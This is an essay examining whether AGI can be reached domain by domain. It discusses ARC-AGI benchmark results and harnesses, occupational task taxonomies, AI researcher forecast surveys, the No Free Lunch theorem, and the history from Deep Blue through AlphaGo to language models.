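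Some of the later progress may have come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a Gemini 3 model that referred to the digit 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the right colours for ARC puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor any colours. The paper infers that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. In Chollet's terms, the model then has far more experience than the few examples in each puzzle suggest, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

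Small systems eventually scored highly on ARC-AGI-2 as well. Entries in the 2026 competition had to run offline on limited hardware. Four teams scored above 85 per cent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### Games without instructions

By then the foundation had moved from puzzles to games. ARC-AGI-3, which it launched on 25 March 2026, consists of hundreds of original turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by experimenting and then plan a way to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

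Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with the number taken by people seeing the game for the first time, so trying moves at random lowers the score. The score measures experience within the game, but not the time a model spends thinking between moves or its practice during training.

The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the starting position as 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for the best AI. The human figure means that every game has people who can solve it, not that any one person can solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

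Models still scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it.

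### The same model with and without its memory

That software, called a harness, passes the game to the model, sends the model's moves back and determines what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI had complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn from a record of moves and brief notes. When that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without features specific to one company keeps comparisons fair.

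For Astra, the foundation ran both versions. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These were some of the scores on games that are not public:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
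|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning made a large difference with the standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. This may be because Astra used much of its effort in the standard harness to reconstruct what it had already worked out. With the adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledged that this was wrong.

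The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the higher score, which OpenAI cited in declaring an AGI era, depended on the adapter. The headline overstates this, because the adapter lets the model keep its own thoughts between moves but contains no knowledge of the games and does not choose any moves. Human testers also kept their memories between moves, so the adapter is the fairer condition for comparing Astra with people. Measuring progress between models requires holding the harness constant. OpenAI's score still improved greatly on the standard harness, from 7.8 per cent in July to 62.7 per cent in September.

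The lower score is more informative about the combination premise. With the standard harness, the model loses anything it leaves out of its notes by the next turn, so every move is a hand-off from the model to itself. Astra lost 36 points at maximum effort, even though the notes could in principle hold everything necessary and both sides of the hand-off had identical abilities. Separately built specialists would have to pass work between them without the advantage of identical abilities.

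Newer models have reduced this loss without eliminating it. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score with the standard harness, 81.2 per cent. The November table in ARC Prize's *Results* also lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

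Astra can also write specialised programs for itself. In another set-up, where it could write and run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check those predictions against what happened. This resembles Drexler's service development on a very small scale, but the model could learn the game before it wrote the specialised programs.

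### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

ARC Prize counts a system as AGI only if it can learn everything people can, at least as efficiently as they do. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system had reached that point. It repeated this after Astra's result, which it called meaningful progress towards generalisation. Its reason is that the games are a small, tidy sample of what people learn. They take place on a coloured grid, every level has a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Someone learning to run a clinical trial has to cope with patients who drop out, measurements that vary and disagreement about what the trial is for.

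The score also does not show how much practice went into it. A model trained on many similar games could learn a new one in a few moves and still be slow to learn a different kind of task. The foundation tries to prevent this by making its private games unlike the public ones, but it cannot control whether developers train models on games of their own.

According to Faisal, the next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas. The foundation openly replaces each test as soon as machines pass it, which critics may object to. Its stated aim is to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, and a test that machines have passed can no longer do that. The gap will be harder to measure by testing invention than it was with the earlier puzzles and games, because untrained members of the public could solve those, but few of them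 produce genuinely new ideas on demand. If ordinary people also fail ARC-AGI-4, a machine's failure will not show that it falls short of them.

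## Is there a fixed list of human domains?

The domain-by-domain argument relies on a completeness premise, that a finite list of domains covers everything people can do. This premise rules out the possibility that a system could earn a perfect score on every existing test and still lack an ability nobody had thought to test. Defenders of the argument seldom write such a list down, but whether the argument succeeds depends on how they would write it.

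### Ways to divide up work

The nearest thing to a complete list is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, which covers only paid work. It has 23 job families, roughly a thousand occupations and nearly 20,000 tasks, so the number of domains could be any of these, depending on which level one counts. Researchers who need a different division make their own. For example, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) drew up a new taxonomy of scientific tasks to study how scientists use AI in *AI in Science*.

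A statement such as "machines match people in 90 per cent of domains" therefore means little by itself. Suppose machines match people in nine domains out of ten, and the tenth is surgery. If someone splits surgery into 91 operations, none of which a machine can do yet, the score falls from 90 per cent to 9 per cent without any change in the machines.

Whether a claim about every domain is true also depends on how the domains are divided. If translation is one domain, a machine can match human translators on average while doing much worse than they do at poetry. If translating from each language into each other language is a separate domain, the world's roughly 7,000 languages yield about 49 million domains, most of which have no human experts to match. Matching people in every large domain therefore doesn't guarantee matching them in every small one. The reverse inference also fails, because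 it commits the fallacy of composition by assuming that a machine that matches people at each part of a task must match them at the whole.

This leaves a defender of the argument with a trade-off. The matching premise is easy to believe for small domains, such as reading an X-ray, but even a long list of them may not cover everything a doctor does. Large domains, such as running a hospital, make the completeness premise easy to believe, but the matching premise then requires a machine that can run a hospital, and a win at chess is little evidence that a machine can do that.

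### When a job is more than its tasks

O\*NET's tasks for nurses include recording vital signs and giving medicines. A nurse also has to decide which patient to see first, notice when a doctor's instruction makes no sense, and deal with whatever else happens on the ward. One could add all three to the list, but the last is closer to a description of general competence than to a domain like chess, where one can set a standard test and compare scores.

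Economists face a similar problem when they estimate how much AI could affect each occupation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes several methods. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts judge whether whole occupations could be automated, then used machine learning to extend those judgements to other occupations. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined ratings of individual tasks, weighting each task by its importance to the occupation according to O\*NET.

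A weighted average can hide how much an occupation's tasks depend on each other. If a machine can do nine of ten equally important tasks, the occupation scores 0.9, whether a colleague can easily take over the tenth or the other nine are useless without it. Rating whole occupations avoids this problem, but *AI and jobs* points out that it can ignore differences between the tasks within an occupation, and that employers often respond to new technology by rearranging those tasks.

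Tasks also affect one another, so speeding up one can add work to others. In a survey of more than 600 scientists, Codreanu and colleagues found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. The scientists also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing and that AI's output needed substantial checking.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

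The best evidence that the division matters comes from surveys of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
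- Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Under both definitions, respondents were to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member.

Each respondent linked three probabilities to three dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent in 2047 for the 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks, and in 2116 for the 774 who answered the one about occupations. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

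Earlier editions found the same gap, including the 2016 survey that Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order of these dates is surprising because an occupation is arguably just a large task, or a bundle of tasks. If it is a task, machines that can do every task can already do every occupation, so FAOL cannot arrive after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so respondents did not necessarily contradict themselves. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

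Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, but the possibilities they offer include the wording of the questions. Some respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied a wait of 34 years. Wording alone can therefore double a forecast, but in 2023 the wait for every occupation was almost four times the wait for every task.

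The gap may also arise because only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this would explain it only if respondents expected disasters that delay AI by decades. Or respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and given the date when employers would actually use the machines. They may also have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks.

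The physical-work explanation fits some of the other answers poorly. When the researchers asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), science (77) and healthcare (56). In the 2016 survey, respondents from Europe, North America and Asia all expected machines to be able to replace surgeons decades before they could replace AI researchers, who do much less with their hands.

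The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be especially hard to automate. The date for "every" occupation depends on the hardest one, which they had just tried to identify. People who answered the question about tasks may not have tried to identify the hardest task. The survey's combined forecast for one task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2050, three years later than its forecast for every task.

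Respondents may also have taken tasks to be narrow and well specified, and occupations to include broader responsibilities. If so, they expected machines to need decades of further progress after mastering every task before they could do every job, and were rejecting the completeness premise for lists of tasks. But the survey did not ask what respondents meant by a task, so the gap is better evidence that the phrase "everything people can do" is ambiguous than that the premise is false.

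Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends pooling the answers to both questions, which gives a single date of about 2073. Pooling makes sense if the questions differ only in wording, but if they describe different events, the pooled date isn't a forecast of either one.

Both of the 2023 dates are now old. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still cited 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey, but AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer edition, from 2024. Its respondents also underestimated progress in at least one domain. According to Todd, their median forecast for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came 28 years earlier.

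### People keep inventing new work

A list of human domains would also have to change as people's work changes. The economist David Autor and colleagues compared job titles in American census records and estimated that about 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had job titles added after 1940. A machine that had mastered every job on the 1940 list would have covered the work of only about 40 per cent of workers in 2018.

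However, a new job title does not always mean new work. In Korinek and Suh's model, new jobs only combine old tasks. If the tasks are small enough, the list might never need to grow, but combining them then becomes the hard part. For example, every novel uses the same few dozen letters and punctuation marks, but a machine that can type them all cannot necessarily write a novel.

If the list does grow, machines could keep improving and never catch up. Suppose the number of domains grows steadily at a rate *g*, and machines match people in each new domain *L* years after people have mastered it. The share of domains in which machines still trail people is then

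1 − e^(−*gL*).

If the list of domains grows by 2 per cent a year and machines lag by ten years, they trail people in about 18 per cent of domains. A one-year lag leaves about 2 per cent, and a five-week lag about 0.2 per cent. The share stays above zero as long as there is any lag, so the valid version of the argument, which needs a finite list, fails. For most practical purposes, though, a world in which machines are always five weeks behind would be hard to distinguish from one in which they have caught up.

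A defender can also reply that there may be no lag, because people have to learn new work too. A newly invented game has no human experts, and a machine that learns it as fast as people do never falls behind. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model automation as a race in which machines take over old tasks while people create new ones, and they assume that people start with an advantage in the new tasks. That assumption is reasonable for the past two centuries, when machines could do only what somebody had designed them to do, but it need not hold for machines that can learn.

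The reply works, but it relies on the argument's strongest possible conclusion, that one system will be able to learn domains nobody prepared it for. A growing collection of narrow programs would always lag behind, because someone would have to build a program for each new domain. There is now some evidence that machines can learn quickly enough, such as GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But those games take minutes or hours to learn, while a new occupation can take years.

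AI itself creates new work for people. The scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed now spend effort checking AI's output, which few of them would have done a decade ago. Whether people keep this work depends on whether machines can do the checking as well. In mathematics, proof-checking programs often can, but a hypothesis about a drug still needs an experiment.

### Are people general at all?

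Some critics reject the idea that human abilities amount to general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), by Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, argues that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had already defended this view in public. The paper distinguishes two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost any speciality, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because they depend on defining generality by what people can do.

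Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. Ordinary computers now play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him is not especially hard. In their view, people are bad at chess, and Carlsen looks good only compared with other people. People evolved to survive in the physical world, so they adapt well to similar tasks and poorly to many others. People also cannot do some things that other animals do well, such as navigating by echolocation.

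Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had replied to LeCun on the social network X in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. Hassabis makes the more modest claim that the brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

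Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time, memory or data, so in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right about the fraction. For example, if a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to every string of 100 binary digits without any pattern, the only way to learn it is to memorise about 10³⁰ separate answers, which neither a brain nor a computer could do. Much of what the two sides say is compatible, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do if it had no such limits, while his critics are describing what it can do in practice.

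Neither side's view weakens the completeness premise much, because the premise is about the abilities people have and does not require those abilities to be general. If anything, blind spots help the domain-by-domain argument, because they leave fewer abilities for a machine to match. For example, it would not have to echolocate or play chess better than Carlsen.

The critics' argument counts more against the word "general" in AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This goal is more demanding than AGI defined by breadth, so anyone who thinks it achievable already accepts most of what the domain-by-domain argument is supposed to prove.

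The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, has said that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. She thinks people have several cognitive abilities that trade off against one another. For example, young children are good at exploring unlikely possibilities, while adults are better at using what they already know. If she is right, no one has the full range of human abilities at any one age. A machine might avoid the trade-off by switching between an exploratory program and a more focused one, but that assumes the two would work well together.

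Steven Pinker wrote in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it doesn't define "smarter". The mystical descriptions treat intelligence as a power that can solve any problem. A list of domains avoids both faults if someone writes it down, because one can then test a machine on each item.

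### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, which they summarise as saying that no single general-purpose method works best for every problem. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. It concerns methods that search for a good value of an unknown function *f* by trying one input after another, without repeating any. The inputs and values come from finite sets. For any two such methods, *a*₁ and *a*₂,

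Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*, *m* is the number of inputs tried, and *d* is the sequence of values found. In other words, if every function counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average.

A related theorem of Wolpert's covers learning, and a small example shows why it is true. Suppose there are four lamps, each on or off, which makes 16 patterns. A learner sees three lamps and has to guess the fourth. Each pattern with the fourth lamp on has a match that differs only in having it off. Averaged over all 16 patterns, every method of guessing is therefore right half the time, whether the learner copies the third lamp, does the opposite or tosses a coin.

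The result depends on giving every pattern equal weight. If an electrician has wired the third and fourth lamps to the same switch, copying the third lamp always predicts the fourth correctly. The real world has many such regularities. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, objects stay where people leave them, and sentences follow a grammar. Most possible functions have no such regularities. If writing out a function in full takes a million binary digits, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least eleven digits shorter. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over patternless functions that nobody would want to learn.

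The theorem implies that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, and that no learner can be better than the others at everything. This is a fair objection to any definition of AGI that includes all computable tasks. But the theorem does not imply that a system must be worse at surgery to be better at translation. It could be better than its rivals at both if it were worse on patternless functions. The useful assumptions need not be narrow either. An expectation that objects persist helps with surgery, cooking and driving. People do well at many different tasks, even though the theorem applies to them too.

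Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about resources that does not depend on the theorem. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, the share for each one approaches zero, so a specialist with the same energy will do better. But the human list is finite, and what a system learns for one task can help with others. Suppose each of ten tasks needs 90 units of training in knowledge common to all ten and 10 units specific to that task. Ten separate specialists need 1,000 units, while a single system needs 190. If the tasks have nothing in common, the single system saves nothing, and if they interfere with one another, it does worse. Goldfeder and colleagues cite machine learning research that has found both benefits and interference from learning tasks together.

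They also have practical evidence for specialisation. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed specifically to predict protein shapes, was far more accurate than earlier methods. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised AI models in science, and found that scientists use them alongside general language models. The language models help with analysis, coding and writing, while the specialised ones make predictions and generate data. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. That may be good advice for engineers, but the breadth sense of AGI requires only that one system match people at both jobs. It doesn't have to beat every specialised machine, and it could use AlphaFold as a tool.

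### Replacing "everything" with a written list

A defender can avoid most of these difficulties by replacing the claim about everything people can do with a claim about a named set of tasks. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and warns that other definitions lead to different forecasts.

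Suppose the list is all the cognitive work that people did for pay in 2025. The list is finite and can't grow, because the year is over. Blind spots and the No Free Lunch theorem don't matter. The matching, persistence and combination premises still have to be true, but only of the items on this list. The argument then has a narrower conclusion, that one system will be able to do the paid cognitive work of 2025. Such a system would transform the economy even if people had moved on to other work by then.

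The list still has to include whole jobs as well as their parts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires a system to do only 90 per cent of each occupation's non-physical tasks, so a system could meet it while failing at the tasks that the rest of the job depends on. Requiring that the system could also replace the worker would close this gap, but the test would be slower and more expensive to run.

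A list like this makes machines' progress easier to measure. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, from people experienced in the relevant jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at most such tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

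Mertens and colleagues also found that AI had improved steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. Because AI is improving at these tasks together, exactly how text-based work is divided matters less. But the researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt, and they counted work of minimally sufficient quality as a success, a standard that might be too low for a worker to keep a job.

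Paid work is also a broad category. It includes what nannies, therapists and comedians do, so most human abilities are on the list because someone earns a living from them. It mostly leaves out activities in which it matters who does them, such as being someone's parent or friend. A machine could look after a child as well as a nanny does, but that wouldn't make it the child's mother.

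## Were past milestones steps towards general intelligence?

The continuity premise is that earlier successes are evidence of later ones. We can test it against seventy years of milestones by asking whether the method behind each milestone later worked anywhere else.

### Predictions from 1957

In a November 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected their abilities to grow rapidly until, in "a visible future", they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind (passage reprinted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). He had only a few programs as evidence. The most impressive was the Logic Theorist, which he and Newell had built with Cliff Shaw and which had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia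 Mathematica*, a treatise on logic.

The lecture also contained four predictions for the next ten years. The best known, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* also cites, was that a computer would be the world chess champion. The others were that a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, that a computer would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction thirty years late. EQP's 1996 proof of the algebra conjecture arguably fulfilled the theorem prediction, about as late. Nobody can say exactly when the music prediction was fulfilled, and most theories in psychology are still not programs.

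By 1997, computers had won at chess and proved a new theorem, as Simon and Newell had predicted, but the range of problems they could handle was still nowhere near that of the human mind. This is a bigger problem for the continuity premise than the delay, because general ability was supposed to come with the two milestones.

### The monkey and the moon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success is a step on a path that leads to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the idea against AI researchers for decades. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his description of the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at the end of it, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared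 this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch. But it can climb no higher than the top of the tree, and reaching the moon takes a rocket, which is not built on anything learned from climbing. Someone who measured only the monkey's height would see steady progress and have no warning that it was about to end.

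Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists more recent examples. People hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and a headline called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. She also describes how often such hopes had failed. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. By the mid-1970s, critical reports in Britain and the United States had led both governments to cut funding sharply. In the 1980s, companies invested in expert systems, programs made of rules that human specialists had written. These programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had also relied on common sense that they never put into the rules.

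Mitchell's history shows that people have often been wrong to call something a first step, but some early successes are first steps. The Wright brothers' first powered flight lasted twelve seconds, and engineers got from there to airliners. The fallacy is to assume, without evidence about the steps in between, that an early success will lead to the final goal.

### Two kinds of reply

Dreyfus had written that AI was stagnating after its early successes. Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, replied in a scathing draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that the programs were steadily improving and that outsiders mistook a maturing field for a stagnant one. He compared AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners each solved specialised problems and couldn't have built an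 aeroplane alone. Papert also objected that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the sensible question was how well a particular computer played. A chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

Papert's best point was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Capacity turned out to matter a great deal. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks had existed since the 1970s but became powerful around 2010, thanks to huge datasets and fast parallel chips as well as better training methods.

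However, Papert's evidence of steady improvement doesn't answer the objection about the monkey, which was also improving steadily. Chess programs got better almost every year from the 1960s until they beat Kasparov, but nobody could tell from this whether machines would learn to translate.

The critics who responded to Mitchell's paper in an online forum in 2021 had a better argument. One agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited practice data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could do few-shot learning. A user could type a few examples of a new task into the prompt, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly with no further training. This is relevant evidence about the method, because general intelligence is supposed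 to include the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

The same critic also thought that if chess and Go had turned out to be easy for machines, mathematics and physics might be too. Another participant objected that chess and Go are finite games on small boards, while mathematics is open-ended. Events in 2026 have supported the critic's view of mathematics.

### How Deep Blue won

The Computer History Museum describes chess as an intellectual's game, associated with logic and strategy, which Turing, Simon, Newell and other founders of computing treated as a marker of intelligence. The number of possible games was another reason to expect that playing well would take understanding. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so a game of 80 moves, counting each player's moves separately, could go in about 35⁸⁰ (roughly 10¹²³) ways, far too many for any computer to examine. In his 1979 book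 *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program able to beat everyone at chess would be only a chess player. He thought such a program would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

But a program can look just a few moves ahead instead of examining whole games. It scores each resulting position and works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. Looking six moves ahead means scoring 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion.

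Several researchers, including Newell and Simon, independently invented a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning, which greatly reduces the computation needed. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that one possible reply to another move would lose it a queen. It can reject that second move without looking at the other 34 replies, because one bad reply is enough to make the move worse than the one it already has. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to score only about 2 × 35³ positions, or 86,000. The same computer can then look about twice as far ahead.

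Deep Blue combined this method with 480 custom chips that examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. The chips scored positions on about 8,000 features, such as king safety. IBM's engineers had chosen and weighted these features with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue also had a library of openings and a database of endgames. *ComputerChess History*, written while Kasparov was still beating the best machines, had correctly predicted that hardware and software together would defeat the best human players at a game people thought uniquely human.

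Almost none of this was useful outside similar games. To use Deep Blue's method, a programmer needs a complete list of legal moves, rules that determine exactly what each move does, and a formula for scoring the results. A translator has no list of legal sentences, and nobody can write a formula that scores a translation. The method failed even at Go, whose rules are as definite as those of chess. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and the value of a stone can depend on what happens a hundred moves later, so nobody could write a good scoring formula. A program first beat one of the world's leading Go players 19 years after Deep Blue's victory.

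After Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings.

### From AlphaGo to Gato

The program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had learned much of what Deep Blue's engineers had written by hand. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's neural networks on about 30 million positions from games between people, then had it play against itself. One network proposed promising moves, and another estimated who was winning, which took the place of the scoring formula. AlphaGo used both to guide its search. At each position, it explored the move *a* with the highest value of

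Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √N / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

Q(*a*) is the average result of the lines explored so far after move *a*, and P(*a*) is the probability the first network gave that move. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, *n*(*a*) is how many of those visits tried move *a*, and *c* is a constant. The second term starts large for moves the network rated as probable and shrinks as the search tries them, so the program tries those moves early and then relies more on their average results.

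DeepMind's later systems needed less and less human knowledge:

| System | What changed | What one trained network could do |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Learned from human games and from playing itself | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No human games | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Nothing specific to Go except the rules | Go, chess or shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | No rules for looking ahead, so it learned to predict what its moves would lead to | One board game or one Atari game |
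| Gato (2022) | No search or self-play, only imitation | 604 different tasks |

AlphaZero's method was very different from Deep Blue's. It beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It compensated by being better at selecting which positions to examine, an ability it learned through the same training procedure in chess, shogi and Go.

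The training procedure became general, but the trained systems stayed narrow. An AlphaZero network that had mastered chess could not play Go, so DeepMind had to train another from scratch. The systems also needed far more practice than people do. Grace and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had played about 100 million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in Lee Sedol's life. That much practice is practical for a game a computer can simulate, but not for surgery.

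Gato was the first of these systems with real breadth. A single network with about 1.2 billion adjustable values could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It scored at least half as well as an expert on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, though the experts were mostly specialised programs that it had learned to copy. DeepMind built Gato with almost none of the methods that had made AlphaGo successful, so it continues the series less than it appears to. Instead, DeepMind turned words, images, button presses and joint movements into a single kind of sequence and trained the network to predict what came next, as language models do.

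### Why breadth came from language

A language model learns by predicting text. Given the words *x*₁ to *x*ₜ₋₁, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to reduce

−Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

The actual next word adds 1 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 3 if the model gave it one eighth. This formula doesn't refer to any particular domain. But people have written about nearly everything they do, so a model that gets better at predicting text has to learn some medicine to continue a medical article, and some algebra to continue a proof.

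Language also solved the problem of telling a system what to do. AlphaZero can only try to win, whereas a user can ask a language model for a translation in the same words they would use with a person. Developers also need only text, which the internet supplied in huge amounts, instead of a simulator and a definition of winning for each task.

In 2021 Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that machines seemed unable to transfer their abilities to domains they had not trained on. When he asked her again in July 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she said that she had been referring to a model that played Atari games, and that she "never would've dreamed" that training on human language and images could get so far. She now doubts that "transfer" is the right word for models that have trained on everything, since in some sense they don't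 have to transfer anything.

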